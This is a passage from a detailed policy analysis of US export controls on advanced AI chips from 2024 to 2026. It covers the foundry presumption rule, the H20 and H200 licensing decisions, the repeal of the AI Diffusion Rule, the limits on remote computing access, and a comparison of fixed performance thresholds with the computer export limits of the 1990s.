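A designer that BIS had not approved could still be "authorised" if it had no Chinese parent and was headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5. Until 13 April 2026, such a designer only had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passed to BIS every quarter. After that date it also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied.

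This route still relies on the designer's word, which had proved unreliable in the Sophgo case. BIS limited the risk by excluding designers based in China or in places such as Singapore, which belongs to neither group. To catch front companies set up in trusted countries, BIS relied on a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the designer lacks a website, has a phone number with the wrong country code, or is paying more than the market price. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it has to investigate further before going ahead.

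### Counting transistors

A Chinese designer cannot become approved or authorised, so it depends on the transistor count. The finished product must have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and BIS offers a simple way to estimate the number:

Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area of silicon

The density is the highest the manufacturing process allows. The company adds up all the advanced logic silicon in the package and leaves out silicon made with older technology. Suppose a process can fit 100 million transistors into each square millimetre:

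| Finished product | Estimated transistors | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of 280 mm² | 28 billion | Yes |
| Two pieces of 280 mm² packaged together | 56 billion | No |
| One piece of 330 mm², without HBM | 33 billion | No, but it would pass the higher limit for 2027 |

The second row shows the workaround that worried BIS. A foundry making only the 28-billion-transistor piece would have had no warning under the old 50-billion-transistor test. Under the new rule, someone BIS trusts has to check the finished package. A Chinese company designing phone chips can still use TSMC, as long as the chips have few enough transistors and TSMC or an approved company packages them.

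The formula usually overestimates the number of transistors, because designers do not fill every part of a chip as densely as they could. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, but the formula gives about 75 billion, using a density of roughly 91 million per square millimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. For borderline cases, BIS allows a closer estimate based on the design file, though it says a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse such files.

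BIS expected ordinary chips to gain transistors, so for products without HBM it raised the limit from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion for shipments in 2029 or later. It did not mention 2028, so under a literal reading the limit falls back to 30 billion that year. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover 2028 as well.

### Rules that amended each other

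The foundry rule also changed the two rules before it. The Diffusion Rule had created two exceptions that foundries might use, one for partner countries and one for manufacturing and storage. A day after publishing them, BIS narrowed both exceptions. For 3A090.a chips shipped separately, they would cover only chips from approved or authorised designers.

The changes to the December 2024 rule were larger. BIS had taken the limits in its December test for advanced memory factories from an industry roadmap. It then found that the figures did not match the memory that factories were really making:

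| Test for advanced memory | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | Less than 0.0019 µm² | Less than 0.0026 µm² |
| Storage density | More than 0.288 gigabits per mm² | More than 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Vertical connections through each piece of silicon | No test | More than 3,000 |

A factory that met any one of these counted as advanced. More Chinese factories now met the definition, so their suppliers had to check them again after about six weeks. BIS also corrected the mix-up between gigabytes and gigabits in the note. It extended the strict equipment rule for the 16 "Footnote 5" organisations to every advanced logic or memory factory in Macau or a D:5 country, whether or not the owner was on the Entity List.

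BIS then had to correct the foundry rule. In the table at the top of 3A090, it had written that the worldwide licence requirement applied to the "entire entry, except 3A090.a", when it meant that the requirement applied to 3A090.a. Another part of the EAR contained the correct version, so a careful exporter could have found the mistake, but many exporters look at the table first.

BIS published the correction on 14 February under the same title as the rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The correction reprinted the note on the presumption without fixing the gap for 2028. It also left in place a sentence under which foundries were to presume a chip was controlled if its transistor count was "below" 30 billion. In the January preamble, BIS had correctly described the presumption as applying to counts above the limit.

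| | December 2024 rule | AI Diffusion Rule | Foundry rule | February correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | 14 February 2025 |
| Took effect | 2 December 2024 | 13 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | 11 February 2025 |
| Companies had to comply | 2 December for some parts, 31 December for others | 15 May 2025; 15 January 2026 for some security conditions | 31 January 2025 | No separate date |
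| Comments due | 31 January 2025, later moved to 14 March | 15 May 2025 | 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2025 |
| Protected shipments had to finish by | 3 February 2025 | 16 June 2025 | 3 March 2025 | No separate date |

The dates meant that for three and a half months BIS applied stricter rules to chips that might be AI chips than to known AI chips, a result it confirmed in the correction. A foundry that could not overcome the presumption faced the worldwide licence requirement from 31 January, while a distributor selling H100s to a local company in Poland did not face it until 15 May.

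Foundries also had to send BIS their first quarterly report by 31 May. The binding text required it to cover shipments from 15 January, the day before the rule took effect, but the preamble gave the starting date as 31 January.

The new comment deadline gave companies six more weeks to respond to the December rule, but anyone who had already drafted a response had to check it against the amended text. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 15 comments on the foundry rule. When the comment period ended, foundries had been following the rule for six weeks.

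## April 2025 to November 2026: letters, a rule left unenforced, and its repeal

For most of 2025 the government changed the controls on AI chips through a letter, a press release, guidance and decisions on individual licences, without amending the EAR. Only two of the changes in this table were made through published rules.

| Date | What the government did | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20 | Letter |
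| 13 May 2025 | Stopped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Press release |
| 13 May 2025 | Warned about Huawei chips, AI training and diversion | Guidance |
| July and August 2025 | Began approving H20 sales to China | Individual licences |
| 15 January 2026 | Opened case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Final rule |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that the headquarters test still applied | Guidance |
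| 17 June 2026 | Explained the guidance of 31 May | Published answer |
| 19 November 2026 | Repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and limited remote computing | Interim final rule |

### The H20 letter and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the October 2023 limits, which did not cover the speed of a chip's links and memory. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway. The requirement applied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), the other D:5 countries, and companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, according to Nvidia's notice to investors (2025). Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

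The letter also covered any other circuit that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", which is about 4,000 gigabytes per second for memory and 900 for interconnect. Both measures now applied to Nvidia, while 3A090 stayed the same for everyone else.

The measures made sense, since the H20's fast memory made it good at running language models, but the wording left the limit unclear. A chip with memory at 3,500 gigabytes per second and links at 800 falls short of both H20 figures, but it might still count as a "combination", and Nvidia's notice gives no formula for deciding. Nvidia could ask BIS, but a Chinese customer planning its next order had to guess.

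Fortune (2025) reported that in late July 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales. The licence requirement stayed, but officials began granting licences, though exactly when is a little unclear. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began reviewing licences in late July and that a few Chinese customers had since received them. Its filing, quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* (2025), dates the licences to August. By 27 August Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them.

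In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. But Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out this requirement, according to Fortune (2025). So companies had to allow for a charge that was not in the EAR when planning their prices.

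The reversal is hard to reconcile with the reason officials gave in April. Individual licences let officials choose the buyers, which may reduce the risk of a chip reaching a supercomputer, but a trade truce and a share of the revenue do not reduce that risk.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department said it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule mainly because the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the repeal and a later replacement, but gave no date for either. It updated the press release on 16 May, according to Akin Gump's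 *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents that tightened the controls in other ways.

The most unusual one concerned chips that China makes for itself. General Prohibition 10, an old provision of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store or service an item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this to Chinese chips in three steps:

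1. A Chinese chip that reaches the 3A090 limits was probably designed with US software, or made on equipment derived from US technology, or both.
2. Its designer therefore probably needed a BIS licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chip.
3. Unless they had those licences, anyone who now uses the chip may be breaking the law too.

BIS said it would apply this presumption to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that installed Ascend 910Cs could therefore face US penalties, up to imprisonment, even if no American company had taken part in the sale. To be safe, the operator had to confirm with its supplier that both licences existed. BIS exempted anyone who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

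The 3A090 limits had so far restricted which chips Chinese buyers could easily get, and now they also identified Chinese chips that the rest of the world should avoid. The presumption is based on probability, though, and BIS offered no evidence about particular production runs of the three Ascend chips.

The second document, a policy statement from BIS (2025), covered suppliers who know that a company renting out computing power will use their chips to train AI models for customers based in China or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) explains that such training is a warning sign the supplier must resolve. The supplier needs a licence under this policy only if it also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same test applied to data centres that already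 had the chips and to Americans who helped with the training.

In the third document, BIS listed 11 new warning signs of diversion and recommended seven checks. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) mentions signs such as customers who ordered no advanced chips before October 2022, deliveries to residential addresses, and company websites whose English version differs from those in other languages.

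None of this amended the EAR, but it could still change what companies had to do. Many duties in the EAR depend on what an exporter "knows", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. Once BIS has told the industry that a kind of deal is risky, a seller will struggle to claim it didn't know. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the guidance could in this way create licence requirements for items that companies could otherwise have exported freely.

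### Eighteen months in the regulations

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the EAR until 19 November 2026. Until then, exporters reading the regulations found a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, mixed in with requirements that it still enforced.

Lawyers gave their clients similar practical advice but described the legal position differently. Kirkland & Ellis wrote in May 2025 that the rules from before January 2025 "would now continue to apply", including the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents. Pillsbury warned that the Diffusion Rule remained in force. Neither reading settled how to treat the control on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster noted in June 2025 that BIS had not addressed this control, and that it might disappear or come back in another form. Developers that wanted to send weights to a customer in a country such as Brazil therefore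 had to decide how far to rely on a press release.

The worst confusion came from how BIS had rearranged the text. It had put the October 2023 headquarters test, which covers sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In the Diffusion Rule, it moved the test for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, to section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the later doubts to this move. If BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, it might not be enforcing the older headquarters requirement within it either.

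Under the looser reading, a supplier in early 2026 needed a licence to sell the weaker chips in 3A090.b to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because section 744.23 still required one. The supplier could send the same subsidiary Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS can hardly have intended that. But Kessler had told his officials not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule", and had made no exception for any part of it.

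Commerce sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026, but BIS had not published one by the end of May, when the confusion became a political problem. On 29 May an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence for such sales. It explained that BIS had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", whereas the headquarters test dated from 2023.

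A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). Some officials seem to have been less sure. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a dispute inside the administration over whether its policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Trade lawyers saw the document more as a clarification than as a new restriction, according to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

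BIS has the better legal argument, and Kirkland & Ellis had reached the same answer a year earlier. That was little comfort to a seller that had relied on the looser reading, because BIS's position meant that its sales had been violations all along. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review past deals and consider reporting problems voluntarily, and pointed out that BIS had mentioned its self-disclosure procedure in the guidance. (The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, belongs to the same dispute over sales in South-East Asia.)

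Exporters then asked whether the guidance covered only the chips and computers in the ".a" paragraphs or also products in the related ".z" paragraphs, such as encryption equipment that contains a controlled chip. On 17 June, BIS answered in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered both, and referred readers to the second paragraph of the original guidance.

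### January 2026: the H200 and a new pair of limits

In the middle of this period BIS published a rule that made some chips easier to sell to China. From 15 January 2026 it would review applications case by case for chips below two limits: a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register text names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The makers' published specifications show how the limits fit them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

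MI325X: 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 TPP

| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit | Below both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The MI325X is only 81 points under the TPP limit, so BIS probably took that figure from AMD's chip and rounded it up. The H200 is well under both limits. Nvidia's next generation, which includes the B200, exceeds both.

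The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, faster memory and equally fast links. In April 2025 BIS had stopped sales of the H20 because of its memory and links. Nine months later it was willing to consider sales of the H200, which still needed a licence that officials could refuse.

To get case-by-case review, an applicant has to certify several things and support them with data:

- Filling the Chinese order will not delay any American customer's order for any of the applicant's advanced chips, beyond normal lead times.
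- The exports will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total computing power shipped to China and Macau in that product will be no more than half of what has gone to American customers.
- The chips will not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and such users will not get remote access to them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips before they leave.

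The buyer must also describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The one-half limit applies to cumulative shipments. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers since the product's launch, it could send up to 300,000 to China, and each new American sale would raise the ceiling. A chip with few American sales gets a small allowance, and one designed only for China gets none, so the rule gave Nvidia no reason to design another H20.

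According to BIS's summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the binding text of the amended regulations doesn't include that condition. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 20,000 would seem to qualify under the regulations but not under the summary.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from there straight to China, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. This lets the laboratory test them and also makes them US imports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US introduced a higher tariff in parallel, with the same performance thresholds. The tariff may have given the government the legal basis for collecting a share of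 the China trade that the 15% arrangement lacked.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get a license for H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

BIS estimated that the extra 100 applications a year would take companies 28.3 hours in all, or about 17 minutes each. That is hard to believe for an application with nine certifications and a laboratory report.

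### November 2026: the repeal

BIS filed the next rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It formally ends the Diffusion Rule but also does much more. The rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", which are the same chips as before. Under an executive order, the government now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI".

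A press release from BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is a striking description of an amendment to BIS's own regulations, and it suggests that other parts of the government had taken over the subject after the events of May.

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, but it did not restore the text of December 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. A Taiwanese-made AI chip sold to Poland is therefore still subject to the EAR, even though the seller no longer needs a licence for an ordinary Polish buyer.

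BIS went back to requiring licences for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added five more because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, can still receive chips there without a licence if the seller reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

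This list is much shorter than the Diffusion Rule's and has no national quotas. However, a local data-centre company in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor does not need.

### A limit on rented computing

The largest new control concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as nobody involved knew of a forbidden use. BIS had asked for comments on this problem in October 2023.

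It has now dealt with the problem by controlling the chips that go into the data centre, which leaves most of its old opinion standing. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is small in terms of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757 H100s

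12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or train a small model.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. But a customer might be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The customer could not easily combine these chips to train one large model, but could use them to run copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster expected the public comments to focus mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power across sites.

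The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, so building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the control.

In May 2025, a supplier had to ask what a Chinese customer's model was for, whereas under the new control it has to ask how much computing the customer will get. Quantity is easier to check than purpose, and BIS made much the same argument in October 2022 for controlling chips themselves. The new control has one exception based on purpose, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on this exception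 will presumably have to find out what its customer's software does.

BIS will review applications under the new control case by case. That makes it easier for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary to rent chips than to buy them, since the January rule kept a presumption of denial for its purchases.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They may also face questions about their past conduct. According to Wiley, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access before November 2026, but Morrison Foerster warned that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the new rule about the legal status of earlier deployments. An operator that followed the 2009 opinion would have a good defence, but might have to present it to the same agency that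 decides on its licence.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it ended loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

### Fewer ways past the foundry presumption

BIS also tightened the January 2025 foundry rule. Previously, a designer that BIS had neither approved nor authorised could use a transistor count to overcome the presumption that its chip belonged in 3A090.a. BIS has now narrowed that route for designers in places where AI chips need a licence and those whose ultimate parent is based in one. It wants some control over these companies' use of advanced factories elsewhere.

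This ties the foundry rule to the list of countries. Singapore joined that list on 19 November, so a Singaporean company that designs phone chips may find it harder to get them made in Taiwan, even though its chips have nothing to do with data centres. If the Commerce Secretary adds another country, chip designers there could face the same problem.

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Shipments already under way have a conditional grace period of 30 days.

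## Did the thresholds fall behind each new generation of chips?

BIS set its main limit for AI chips at 4,800 in October 2022 and has not changed that figure since. Every leading data-centre chip Nvidia has released since then has exceeded it. The chips Nvidia kept selling in China without a licence were slowed-down versions of older designs, so new technology explains less of the rewriting than it might seem to.

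BIS told GAO that it updated the rules in October 2023 partly to match the changing pace of the industry, and that it planned further updates, as needed, to keep up with advancing technology.

### Nvidia's leading chips and the 4,800 limit

The speeds in this table are Nvidia's published figures for dense calculations, in trillions of operations per second. The years from 2022 onwards come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*.

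| Chip | Year | Speed × bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 2023 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 × 8 | about 36,000 | 7.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | 15,000 × 4 | about 60,000 | 12.5 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | 29 |

Nvidia says its Rubin system is in full production, and *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson 2026) dates the first volume shipments to August. Nvidia advertises a Rubin speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. That would give a TPP of 200,000, but the advertised speed is a sparse figure, which BIS does not count.

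TPP rose 28-fold in six years, but the chips did not become 28 times as useful for every task. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps public notes on data-centre chips, points out that the B200 and Rubin each combine two pieces of silicon, both about as large as chipmaking machines can print. Each piece of the B200 has a TPP of 18,000, only 14% more than the H100. Much of Rubin's score also comes from its speed on short numbers. Its 16-bit speed of 4,000 gives a figure of 64,000, less than half its official TPP. BIS always uses the highest figure, so the multiple of 29 overstates Rubin's advantage for a developer who needs 16-bit calculations.

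The rule texts confirm that the limit did not change. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same example of a chip at the limit in October 2022 and a year later, when it replaced the old formula with TPP. That revision extended the controls to some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, but kept 4,800 as the point above which density no longer matters. The December 2024 rule added a separate limit for memory. The January 2025 rules changed which destinations needed a licence and what foundries had to presume. According to the Federal Register text, the January 2026 rule amended three parts of the EAR, none of which contains the control list. Its limit of 21,000 TPP affects how officials review an application, and chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more still need a licence.

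A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips without any action by BIS. In 2022, a chip just below the 4,800 limit had about 96% of the A100's computing power and 30% of the H100's. By 2026, it had just over 3% of Rubin's. This suits Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. But the gap between single chips can widen faster than the gap between countries, because a Chinese company can buy more of the slower chips, and each one still does as much work as it did in 2022.

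The same progress also pushes consumer products over the limit. Gaming cards benefit from many of the same improvements as data-centre chips, though their TPP has risen more slowly. Nvidia's RTX 4090 passed 4,800 in 2022, and its successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. The next card down, the RTX 5080, is at about 3,600, so a later version would reach the limit if it were only a third faster.

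The exclusion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote for gaming chips in October 2023 only delays this problem, because its cutoff of 4,800 is also fixed. If ordinary products ever overtake the limit and BIS has to raise it, those products will probably be gaming cards.

Data-centre chips have no such exclusion. A new chip needs little more than 1% of Rubin's computing power to reach the 1,600 minimum, and chips made with current technology easily exceed the density limits. Almost any new AI chip for data centres will therefore fall under 3A090 unless its maker slows it down.

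### What each revision answered

The next table covers sixteen changes that affected AI chips or their memory. It leaves out additions to the Entity List and the October 2023 letter that brought forward a date for Nvidia.

| Date | Change | What it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Extension to Macau | A route through another territory |
| Mid-2023 | Letters covering parts of the Middle East | Probably a third-country route, though officials gave no reason |
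| October 2023 | New test for 3A090 | Chips designed just under a limit |
| April 2024 | Correction | Drafting errors |
| October 2024 | Advance approval of data centres | A change of policy |
| November 2024 | Letter to TSMC | A route through a foundry |
| December 2024 | Limit on HBM | A quantity left unmeasured |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Routes through third countries |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Routes through foundries |
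| February 2025 | Correction | Drafting errors |
| April 2025 | Letter on the H20 | A chip designed just under a limit, with fast memory that the limit ignored |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | A change of policy |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | A change of policy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | A change of policy |
| May and June 2026 | Guidance on the headquarters test | Unclear text |
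| November 2026 | Limit on rented computing, five more countries and the repeal | Routes through third countries |

By this count, six changes mainly dealt with routes, four with policy, three with faulty or unclear text, and three with chips or memory that the existing limits missed. Some could fit more than one group. For example, the October 2023 rule also dealt with third-country routes, and the Diffusion Rule went so far beyond any known route that it could count as a change of policy. Counting it that way would leave five changes for routes and five for policy.

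None of the sixteen was made because a new leading chip was not covered by the limit. The January 2026 rule comes closest to an update for new technology, since BIS set the rule's figures to fit chips that were no longer the newest. But those chips were well above 4,800 and already needed a licence, and BIS was deciding that it might now let China have them.

No technical measure would have prevented the policy changes. The Congressional Research Service describes another policy change, on chip-design software. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers they needed licences to sell it to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms.

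Some of the unclear text still caused trouble after BIS had tried to explain it. In August 2026, two months after the guidance on the headquarters test, the House Select Committee on China published a letter asking BIS to make clear that the foundry rule was still in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

BIS replaced the limits for advanced memory factories after six weeks, but they had been wrong from the start, so technology had not overtaken them either.

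### How quickly Nvidia and BIS responded to each other

Three times, Nvidia announced a chip for China about a month after a new restriction.

| Restriction | Chip that followed | Months to the chip | Next US action against it | Months to that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 7 October 2022 | A800, November 2022 | 1 | Rule of 17 October 2023 | 11 |
| Rule of 7 October 2022 | H800, March 2023 | 5½ | Rule of 17 October 2023 | 7 |
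| Rule of 17 October 2023 | H20, November 2023 | 1 | Letter of 9 April 2025 | 17 |
| Rule of 17 October 2023 | RTX 4090 D, December 2023 | 2½ | None | – |
| Letter of 9 April 2025 | Plans for the B30 and B40, May 2025 | 1 | None by September 2025 | – |

These are announcement dates, and deliveries could come later. The Congressional Research Service dates the H20 restriction to May 2025, but Nvidia's notice to investors and Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) both date it to April.

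Designing a new chip takes years, but for the A800, H800 and H20 Nvidia only had to cut back chips it already made. The company had also known since the letter of August 2022 which chips the government wanted to restrict.

BIS took far longer. Nvidia had a data-centre chip for China on sale or announced for about 28 of the 30 months between October 2022 and April 2025. The last cycle in the table ended differently, with China's own internet regulator effectively blacklisting the B40 in September 2025. Nvidia had planned to give the B30 a different kind of memory because HBM was now controlled.

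We can test whether a limit had the wrong number or measured the wrong thing by considering what a different number would have changed. The A800 was already over the performance limit of 4,800 and escaped the rule only because its links to other chips were slower. A lower limit on link speed would have caught it, but Nvidia could then have slowed the links again.

Slower links also mattered less than BIS had expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, described how Nvidia helped DeepSeek get high performance from the chip by adjusting algorithms, software and hardware together. Moolenaar was arguing for tighter controls, but his account fits the view that good engineering can make up for slower links.

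The same exercise works for the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. If BIS had lowered the relevant limit from 2,400 to 2,300, Nvidia could have switched off another 3% of the chip's computing power and left the memory unchanged. The chip would still have run a model for a single user just as fast.

In both cases the problem was what the rule measured, and a different threshold would have helped only until Nvidia adjusted its next chip. It would have helped even less with foundries and foreign subsidiaries, where the chips were above the limit and the difficulty was finding out who had designed them or who was buying them.

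### The computer limits of the 1990s

US officials did have to deal with an outdated threshold in the 1990s, when they controlled whole computers by their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed a licence to ship computers above a certain speed to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. That limit rose quickly, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gives the figures for the main changes up to August 2000.

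| Date | Limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

In the 1990s, officials raised the civilian limit as computers got faster. It rose 27-fold in six years, almost exactly as much as the TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose between 2020 and 2026, but BIS has kept its threshold at 4,800 TPP.

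According to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from February 2000, the executive branch raised the old limits on computers because it believed that machines at those limits had become too widely available to control. A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. That reason does not yet apply to AI chips. It would require a supplier outside US control to sell comparable chips in large numbers, and in 2025 Huawei could not make enough even for China.

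Availability is hard to judge. In the same testimony, GAO complained that the government had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Congress had required the President to justify each increase by assessing what other countries could supply, how the computers could be used militarily and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) reports that the agency repeatedly found these justifications inadequate, including the one for January 2001.

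The January 2002 increase rested on a forecast that proved wrong. The President's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the companies, only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. An industry coalition had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it, without a formal study of foreign supply.

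A separate flaw was that MTOPS applied to one computer at a time, but buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together. By 2000, engineers had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid. A technical advisory committee examined three alternatives, but GAO concluded that none would solve the clustering problem.

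The State Department argued that clustering had made the control ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster was not equal to a single powerful computer. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were easier to build than to run, because without suitable software, people had to manage much of the work by hand.

TPP, which BIS developed with the same advisory committee, has a similar weakness because it applies to one chip at a time. Even with the density test, a buyer can connect thousands of chips like the H20. The 1990s limits had both an outdated number and a poor measure, and officials kept raising the number without changing the measure. With AI chips, nearly all the problems so far have come from the measure rather than the number.

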